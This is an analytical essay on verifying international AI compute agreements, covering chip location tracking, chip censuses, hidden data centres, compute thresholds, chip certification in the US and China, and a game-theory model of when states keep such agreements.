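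Opponents also compare the bill to the Clipper chip and its government back door. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a reasonable answer to fears of government surveillance, but an alignment agreement could not work that way because rival states would need to see at least some of the evidence themselves.

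CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a further objection, that tracking can't replace enforcement. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security has extremely limited resources for catching smugglers. Location checks would give it better leads, but someone would still have to follow them up.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The defence bill's text came out on 8 December and contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson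 and Freifeld, 2026). The tracking requirements had not yet become law, though the House could vote on the bill that week.

### What is ready now

Nvidia already offers a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, that monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool assesses where chips are by using data from the servers and the delay of their signals. It can also check a GPU's integrity cryptographically. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips, like the one in Johor) outside the United States to use the tool.

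Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a server seller who said his customers in Malaysia would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get approval. He also worried that the accompanying US rules would add delays for honest buyers. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or which chip models it will cover.

The tool's coverage is still small. If all 100,000 GPUs were B200s, they would equal about 225,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says the tool will help but concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

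Earlier estimates of how long on-chip mechanisms would take to develop, including the one Ansari cites, ranged from about 18 months to five years. Signed identities and rough location checks became available within that range, and a scheme could start with them now. They would be good enough to catch careless owners and many commercial smugglers.

Existing tools do not yet provide the harder items in the estimate: a key system that rival governments both trust, an enclosure that both expect to withstand an attack by a state, and flexHEG's trustworthy record of what a chip has computed. A certificate issued today could therefore support claims about a chip's identity and approximate location, but not every claim an alignment standard would require.

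Even the identity check doesn't work on much of the hardware in use. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the older H100s and H200s can't use it.

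## Chips made before the scheme or outside it

When a certification scheme begins, no chip has a certificate, and many chips as old as the H100 may never get one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist.

Factories outside the agreement would add to that number. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that 80% of the chips in the planned network would be Chinese, though limited local production could disrupt its 2028 timeline. Inspectors could count those chips as they left the factory only if China joined the agreement. A country outside the agreement that made 100,000 H100-equivalents a quarter would have 1.2 million after three years.

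Inspectors can still monitor some uncertified chips. For example, the chips that Corvane made in February, before it added a security processor, might sit in a data centre that inspectors visit every week. Chips that are neither certified nor monitored are a bigger threat to an agreement.

### Taking a census

Sales records are the obvious place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

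Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how its researchers search satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents. The 15% is a minimum, because the project looks only for large facilities and uses only public sources. An agreement could require owners to declare the rest, and honest declarations from just five owners would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity.

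Inspectors would still have to check the declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as one independent check among several.

A chip census based on sales records can miss large numbers of smuggled chips, as estimates for China suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used sellers' public filings to estimate that Chinese buyers had legally bought over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. If both are right, a census based on the filings would miss more foreign computing power than it counted.

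Parties should also ask for sales records from before the negotiations began, because a government that expects a deal has a reason to set chips aside before anyone counts them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security keep track of sales of US chips. That would give a later census a better starting point, whether or not the United States ever signed an agreement.

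### Dealing with the chips that inspectors find

Owners could have their old chips retrofitted in place. A firmware update can add some functions, but it can't give a chip a private key that has been secret since manufacture, so the certifier would probably have to attach a separate security device and seal it to the server. Once good on-chip controls exist, MIRI is optimistic that retrofitting would take one or two years if the parties were already tracking the chips.

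If all 20.2 million chips were in eight-chip servers, there would be about 2.5 million servers to fit and test. A team that completed ten a day, 250 days a year, would need about a thousand years, so the parties would need about a thousand teams to finish in one year. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open whether devices outside the chip can verify every chip that lacks built-in security.

Inspectors could instead treat the old chips as untrustworthy and monitor them from outside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on the network cables record the evidence, and computers with no outside connection evaluate it separately. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Seals and signing keys can help, but the design never relies on them as its only protection against tampering.

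Verification hardware looks fairly cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts its cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, or 0.1–1% of the cost of each new site. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $10 million to $100 million. But the equipment is still unproven. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

External monitoring is less practical for thousands of small clusters than for large data centres, so the owners of small clusters might have to move them. MIRI's draft would leave large data centres in place and in private hands, and move smaller clusters into monitored facilities where necessary. A university with three H100 servers would lose the machines but could keep using them over the internet, much like renting computing from a cloud company.

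Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's includes consolidating chips into fewer buildings. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, and an operator could cut the power to every chip in a building from one place. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when other monitoring leaves doubt. The main drawback is the space and electricity required. At about one kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, rehousing the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not traced to an owner would take 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

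Scher and colleagues describe introducing their agreement in stages. MIRI has suggested, for example, that monitoring could begin within 10 days at sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and within the following 30 days at those above 10,000. Staging would give inspectors time to prepare, but MIRI acknowledges that it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

Waiting for the old chips to wear out would be cheaper. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, 62% of the old stock would survive for five years and 39% for ten. The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, new production would match the old stock, equivalent to 20.2 million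 H100s, in about 13 months.

But this only makes old chips less important relative to new ones. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, then a stock of old chips that shrinks by 9% a year still becomes 2.7 times as capable each year. Waiting might be enough if the parties care mainly about who is ahead, but it would not help them enforce a permanent ban on a particular ability.

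Destruction is the most expensive option. At the H100's price of about $31,000, replacing 20.2 million chips would cost roughly $630 billion. There is little reason to destroy chips that inspectors can monitor, so destruction makes more sense for old chips that aren't worth moving.

### Searching for undeclared sites

None of these options applies to undiscovered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties controlled all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach a hidden site. Otherwise, they would have to keep searching.

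Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or around 10 megawatts, mainly on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre might occupy only 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it identifiable, because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

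Smaller data centres are harder to notice and far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. If a team of inspectors could visit two sites a week, 13 teams could check 1,325 sites in a year, but 30,000 sites would take nearly 300 teams. Electricity records would not narrow the search much, because millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts. Small sites also employ fewer people who might report them.

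These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The million or so chips that might remain untraced give only a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, and that bound is too high to be reassuring. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their conclusions about concealment are very uncertain.

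They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This is a large gap, because the government in charge of a search might be the one hiding the chips. Satellites can collect images without its permission, but survey aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records usually requires help from its utilities. The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. A rival would presumably want the same ability before it relied on American declarations.

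### Plan A's 98.5%

Plan A in *AI 2040* combines a census, consolidation and external monitoring. Countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Jointly audited data centres, called "whitesites", would hold both existing and new chips, and the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new ones.

Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten the plan's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, though the plan would not require them to reach that figure. The reasoning is that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to most of the others. Kokotajlo similarly estimates that about 99% of computing power is in data centres that governments could declare, according to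 Rodriguez and Cox.

Applied to the present stock, the remaining 1.5% would be

20.2 million × 0.015 = 303,000 chips.

If the untraced 1.5% of chips were all H100s working together in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they could match the largest training runs so far in 19 days and exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in under an hour. The public data leave a larger gap than 1.5%, since a million untraced chips would be about 5% of the stock. Plan A therefore depends on governments learning considerably more from private records and inspections than outside researchers can from public sources.

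The 1.5% is a share of China's chips. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that "at least 98.5% of China's chips" were in audited sites. Plan A's supplement on covert projects instead expresses the risk as a share of the *world's* AI computing power. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so the true figure could be higher.

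Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5% of those would mean hiding about 30,000, whereas 1.5% of the world's stock would be about 300,000, or 15% of China's. A negotiator who heard "98.5%" without knowing which stock it referred to might accept ten times as many hidden chips as she expected.

Plan A tolerates some hidden chips because it expects a secret project to progress slowly. Alexander says the plan calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive advantage. The parties would have to achieve their goals for the agreement before then.

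The argument is plausible if AI progress comes mostly from computing power rather than ideas. Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and a secret project could read it. To limit that advantage, the monitored companies would improve their models mainly by using more chips, which a secret project can't copy. But if someone published a much more efficient training method, the secret project would benefit too, and the decade could shrink.

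The size of the project also matters. According to one of the plan's authors, the relevant branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of a world total of 200 million at the start of 2029. A project with the full 1.5% would have 3 million, six times as many, and would presumably reach its goal sooner.

### How small the remainder must be

In nuclear inspections, too, a small percentage error can be unacceptable. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

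An AI agreement could define its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could complete a prohibited task in a year. The table gives this number for several training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list, and for today's largest training runs, assuming H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. The last row gives the number of H100s that could hold one copy of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, with some memory to spare.

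| Prohibited activity | H100s needed | Share of 20.2 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training above 10^27 operations (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| Matching today's largest runs, 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 | 0.08% |
| Training above 10^25 operations (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 320 | 0.0016% |
| Training above 10^24 operations (Scher and colleagues) | 32 | 0.00016% |
| Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | 0.00008% |

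For a rule on frontier training, the parties need to rule out a hidden group of about 16,000 chips that can work together, but they don't have to find every chip. Three hundred thousand hidden chips would be far too many if one government controlled them all, but much less dangerous if they belonged to thousands of unconnected owners. A building with 16,000 chips would be above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think sites are mostly detectable, at least if nobody has tried to conceal them.

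The margin is small, however. A government willing to wait five years would need only 3,200 chips, and a single site of that size might escape notice. By then the monitored companies would probably have more advanced models, so the delay helps if the aim is to keep anyone from overtaking them, but not if a model at today's frontier would be dangerous in its own right. The lower training limits are even harder to enforce, because no search method in these proposals can reliably find 320 chips, let alone 32.

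A rule against running a dangerous model is more demanding. With 303,000 hidden H100s, someone could run about 19,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model, each serving several users at once. Even if inspectors found 99.99% of the world's chips, the remaining 2,020 could run 126 copies. Consumer cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their count, could run smaller models.

Hidden chips cannot run a model without its weights. If a single copy could do serious harm, the parties would have to keep the weights on certified hardware from the start of training, because no realistic census would find every chip that could run a leaked copy. The rule could not cover a model whose weights developers had already released.

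A census would be more useful if the harm required many copies, as it might if a state wanted to replace a large research workforce with AI systems. Suppose the parties decided that 10,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model were dangerous but 2,000 were not. Running 10,000 copies would take 160,000 H100s, or 0.8% of the present stock. If the census left 1.5% of the world's chips unaccounted for, that would be too many for one state to hold, but 1.5% of China's chips could run only about 1,900 copies.

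## Who sets the line and what keeps parties to it

Someone has to decide how many copies of a model are dangerous, for example 10,000 but not 2,000, before a census can show whether inspectors have found enough chips. Aarne and Petrie would give decisions like this to an international body. It would decide which chips matter for AI, which of those need a guarantee processor, and how large a cluster of other chips may be. They suggest no numbers because the answers depend on the parties' aims and the technology at the time.

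These definitions favor some companies over others. Huawei, for example, sells clusters that make up for slower chips by linking hundreds of them. A limit on the total processing performance (TPP) of single chips would therefore restrict Nvidia more than Huawei, while a limit on clusters would affect the two more equally.

### Three ways to organise the decision

The United States and China could lead a political council, with a joint technical body to test and classify chips for it. MIRI's draft agreement relies on a joint body of this kind. Every party would then use the same register and definitions, but the council could deadlock. Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem for the rules that devices enforce, and their reasoning also applies to thresholds. If every major power has to consent, the one most willing to take risks determines how cautious the whole scheme is. If a supermajority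 is enough, the others can outvote a major power. For example, if a decision needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect the major states to insist on a veto.

A treaty would need a default for when the council can't agree. The safest default would be to treat a new chip as covered until the council decides otherwise, because its maker would then want a quick decision. If new chips were exempt until the council decided, the maker's government could gain by delaying the decision.

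Under mutual recognition, each country would certify its own chips and the others would accept the certificates, so no company would have to show its designs to a foreign laboratory. But Common Criteria, the existing arrangement for security products, does not include China. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, runs the US programme that issues Common Criteria certificates, and Western researchers have linked China's main evaluation centre to the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. Neither government is likely to trust the other's certificates, so each would need the right to pick certified chips at random and test them in its own laboratory.

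The remaining arrangement is the present one, in which each government certifies chips for its own purposes and recognises nobody else's certificates. Two rival governments could build on this by requiring every covered chip to have a certificate from each of them. Each side would then rely only on its own tests, but the two sets of requirements would have to be compatible.

### What China's certificate covers

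On 26 May 2026, two Chinese state bodies published the country's first list of certified AI chips. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that the list has nine chips from seven companies, including Huawei's Ascend 910 and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890. All nine received Level I, the lowest of three grades, and the certificates last three years. *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that a later list put Huawei's newer Ascend 950 at Level II.

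The certificate mainly gives a chip maker access to state customers. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the list as a de facto catalogue for government agencies and large state-owned companies. Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip makers, is not on the May list, but this does not show that its chips failed, because submission is voluntary.

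The assessors examine a product's core technology, its security and its developer's ability to keep supporting it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)* summarises the 2024 guide that sets these criteria for processors, operating systems and databases. 陶 explains that at Level III they also consider whether the key steps of design, development and production took place in China. Nvidia could hardly reach that level, however secure its chips were. But a chip could meet these criteria without any means of recording what it computes, and none of them concerns how its owner trains models.

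Other Chinese documents may be closer to what an alignment agreement needs. Digital Policy Alert also records that the national cybersecurity standards committee adopted specifications for the security functions of AI chips, with methods for assessing them, in January 2026. *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a security standard for data-centre AI chips from the industry association 中国网络空间安全协会, took effect on 28 May. Mutual recognition could start from technical requirements like these because foreign chips can meet them, unlike a requirement to be Chinese.

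However, the two governments disagree about what makes a chip secure. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that China required Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 that could supposedly let someone shut the chip down remotely or track its location. Nvidia disputed the allegations. A location check would be one way for American exporters to comply with the Chip Security Act, so the same feature could get a chip certified in the United States and rejected in China. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree on who may request a chip's location and who receives it.

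### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

Any threshold will become outdated because, as with MIRI's cluster limit, better algorithms make it too lenient and better chips make it more burdensome for ordinary buyers.

The estimate that MIRI cites puts the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year. For chips, one can compare Nvidia's leading data-centre products. The A100 of 2020 has a TPP of 4,992, and the B200, announced in 2024, has about 35,600. The annual growth factor is

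(35,600 ÷ 4,992)^(1/4) ≈ 1.63,

or about 63% a year.

Suppose the parties judge that 1,600 H100-equivalents could train a dangerous model within a year. They set the cluster limit at 100, which leaves a safety factor of 16. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the safety factor disappears after

ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

At a sixfold rate it would last about a year and a half, and at a twofold rate four years.

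At the start, about 44 B200s would reach the limit. Two and a half years later, if chips had kept improving at 63% a year, a leading chip would equal nearly eight H100s, and 13 leading chips would reach the limit. To restore the original safety factor, the parties would have to cut the limit to 6.25 H100-equivalents, which is less than one leading chip. They would have to choose between a smaller margin and a rule that covers anyone with a single leading chip.

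Aarne and Petrie want the international body to keep reviewing its thresholds. It could tighten them if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected, or loosen them if oversight worked well. With the numbers above, a review every five years would leave the parties without a safety margin half the time. An automatic annual reduction would help, since a party that preferred the old limit would then have to persuade the others to keep it.

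Aarne and Petrie also argue that outdated thresholds are less of a problem than critics suppose. Better algorithms usually help the largest developers too, so those developers should stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences against what smaller developers can do. An agreement would then need to govern only the frontier as it moves, and could drop any fixed limit on capabilities.

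This reply works well for risks where defenders benefit from having the better model, such as finding and repairing software flaws. It is weaker for a biological attack, because a better model does not instantly produce and distribute a vaccine. The reply also assumes that the most advanced models keep improving. If an agreement caps everyone's training, as MIRI's would, the largest developers have to stop advancing while better algorithms let smaller ones catch up. The strictest agreements therefore can't rely on this argument.

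### States that can make their own chips

Aarne and Petrie identify a weak point that no threshold review can fix. In a ruleset agreement, a device can enforce a new rule because its old firmware expires, but no such mechanism controls a factory. A state that can produce chips independently could make them without guarantee processors, at a performance level where the agreement used to require these processors. The certified chips already in its data centres would keep enforcing the rules but could not stop anyone from installing new chips beside them.

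In April 2025, when Aarne and Petrie published their report, no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. They suggest that the parties could deliberately preserve this dependence by dividing the supply chain between blocs. China is trying to end its own dependence. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI GPUs delivered in the country in 2025, or 41%, according to Tom's Hardware. Deng expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's AI server market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). Production capacity still limits supply, because all the makers on the May list compete for space at SMIC, whose most advanced stable process is roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres. If China left an agreement, it would still have chips, though slower ones.

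How quickly this would threaten the other parties depends on what they want from the agreement. A state that resumed uncertified production at 100,000 H100-equivalents a quarter would have 16,000 after about 15 days, enough to complete a training run as large as today's largest within a year. It would need about 50 years to match the world's present stock of 20.2 million H100-class chips. An agreement meant to prevent a particular ability could therefore fail within months of the decision to resume production, while one meant to preserve a balance of power would leave much more time to respond. Aarne and Petrie are describing the slower case when they say that a gradual exit would give others a chance to react.

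### A model of when an agreement holds

Since the hardware can't keep a chip-making state in the agreement, the state has to prefer staying. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple game between two rival powers. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most capable AI. The model has four quantities:

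- The value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- **W**, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- **d**, the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which is worth 0. Losing the race is also worth 0.
- **p**, the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Breaking the agreement is worth W × (1 − d) × p on average, so the agreement is stable when

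W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, each side values winning at 1.5 and sees a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if p is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. They think flexHEG devices could reveal a violation quickly enough to make such a large head start very unlikely.

The 10% is partly based on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The result depends more heavily on the value of winning:

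| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Agreement is stable if p is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

In the last row, even a state with no head start would do better to race. Aarne and Petrie say W would be between 2 and 10 if governments valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they have. They choose 1.5 as a reasonable balance, but a reader who thinks great powers are more ambitious can reach the opposite conclusion with the same model.

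Two slips make the model harder to follow. The main text describes 1.5 as a minimum for W, but the appendix correctly uses it as a maximum. The appendix also gives 1/W as the risk above which racing is never worthwhile, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%.

Verification-only agreements do better in the model. If one side starts cheating, the other can immediately use its own chips without restriction, which keeps p close to 50%. Under a ruleset agreement, a state that had secretly learned to defeat the devices could get ahead while its rival's chips still enforced the rules. But a verification-only agreement could collapse faster, because both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready to use.

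Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that they assume conquest by a rival is as bad as extinction. If losing the race were worth half as much as cooperation, the limit on p in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%. They also treat cheating as all or nothing, although real governments might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to open an enclosure.

They say less about mistrust. The game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Suppose p is 65%, which makes the agreement stable by their test, and suppose two sides that break it at the same moment have equal chances. Each side then does better by leaving first unless it is at least 62% confident that the other will stay in. An inaccurate intelligence report could lower that confidence enough to end an agreement that neither side wanted to break.

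The model also assumes that cooperation removes the risk of catastrophe entirely, and that the two sides start with equal chances of winning. If one side had an 80% chance, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that side, slightly more than an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make up the difference.

### What a party would lose by leaving

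Access to chips is the strongest incentive for countries that don't make their own. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on this incentive. An international agency would certify a country's system for regulating frontier AI, and members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country without that certificate. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards.

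Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. Members would first register advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then record who is responsible for each chip and audit those records at random, so that the last recorded holder would have to account for a missing chip. The third phase would add security features to the chips, and in the fourth, members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme. He argues that these countries couldn't rely on stockpiles for long, because developers need each new generation of chips to stay competitive.

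Certifying a country's regulation is easier than certifying millions of chips, and it covers matters that can't be checked in hardware, such as whether regulators examine safety tests properly. But it doesn't show whether a particular data centre complies, and it is hard to enforce after chips are delivered. If a government passes its review, imports 100,000 chips and then abolishes its regulator, the agency can withdraw the certificate, but the chips will keep working unless they need a licence that must be renewed.

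Belfield anticipates complaints that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world into haves and have-nots, and antagonise China. He replies that existing export controls already do much of this and that his scheme at least gives excluded countries a way to join. He also wrote in 2024 that independent supply chains were years if not decades away. That argument is weaker for China, the country that matters most, because Chinese chipmakers hold 41% of their home market, although their chips still lag behind Nvidia's.

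Lighter trade rules could appeal to countries on both sides. The United States could drop its case-by-case review for certified chips, and China could admit certified foreign chips to state purchasing. Belfield suggests that chips with limited networking could go to countries that would not be allowed ordinary ones. But governments can withdraw trade concessions quickly. The Commerce Department abandoned its AI Diffusion Rule four months after announcing it, so a state might hesitate to open its data centres in return for a similar promise.

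For the United States and China, the main incentive to comply is fear of each other's response to a violation. Each has less to lose from a chip embargo than a country like Malaysia, but neither can easily escape a race that the other joins. That fear depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race would be, and certification can do little to change their views.

### Contested chips, expired certificates and closed sites

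Suppose a company called Corvane sells a processor for network equipment, and a rival government claims the processor is an AI chip. Two laboratories, one from each side, could test the same samples, and a third could settle any disagreement. The parties should register the chips during the dispute. Without registration, if Corvane shipped 100,000 chips a quarter and lost the case after six months, 200,000 chips would be in unknown places. If Corvane won, the registry could delete the entries.

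**An expired certificate** doesn't necessarily mean the chip has a problem. The certificates on China's first list expire in May 2029, but the chips themselves won't change on that date. An agreement could treat these chips as covered but uncertified and let owners keep using them under closer inspection until the certifier has reviewed the design. A certificate withdrawn because of a security flaw needs a faster response, since attackers may already know about the flaw.

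Expiry is more serious when it applies to a device's rules, because the device may lock itself. A state could then threaten to disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the approving states extend the old rules. If a single state could extend them alone, it might publicly sign a stricter update while secretly keeping the old rules for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each state's signing key in secure hardware that cannot sign two conflicting updates, but leave the details to future research.

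Military sites are the hardest to inspect. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to make refusal harder. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment, but must then try to resolve the concern another way. No member demanded one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years.

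An AI agreement could use a similar compromise. FlexHEG devices might let a military laboratory prove, without revealing its work, that it was not training a large model, provided that inspectors could confirm that its data did not leave the site. If the host refused even this, the other parties could use the site's power supply to estimate the most chips it could hold. At one kilowatt per chip, a 5-megawatt site could hold about 5,000 H100s. These would need more than three years to match today's largest training runs, but only two or three days to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. The parties could count all 5,000 as uncertified and suspend deliveries of the same number until the host allowed a visit.

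A limited penalty like this allows the host to return to good standing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a proven violation, the offender could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections, but they point out that discovering one secret data centre would make the other parties wonder how many more there were.
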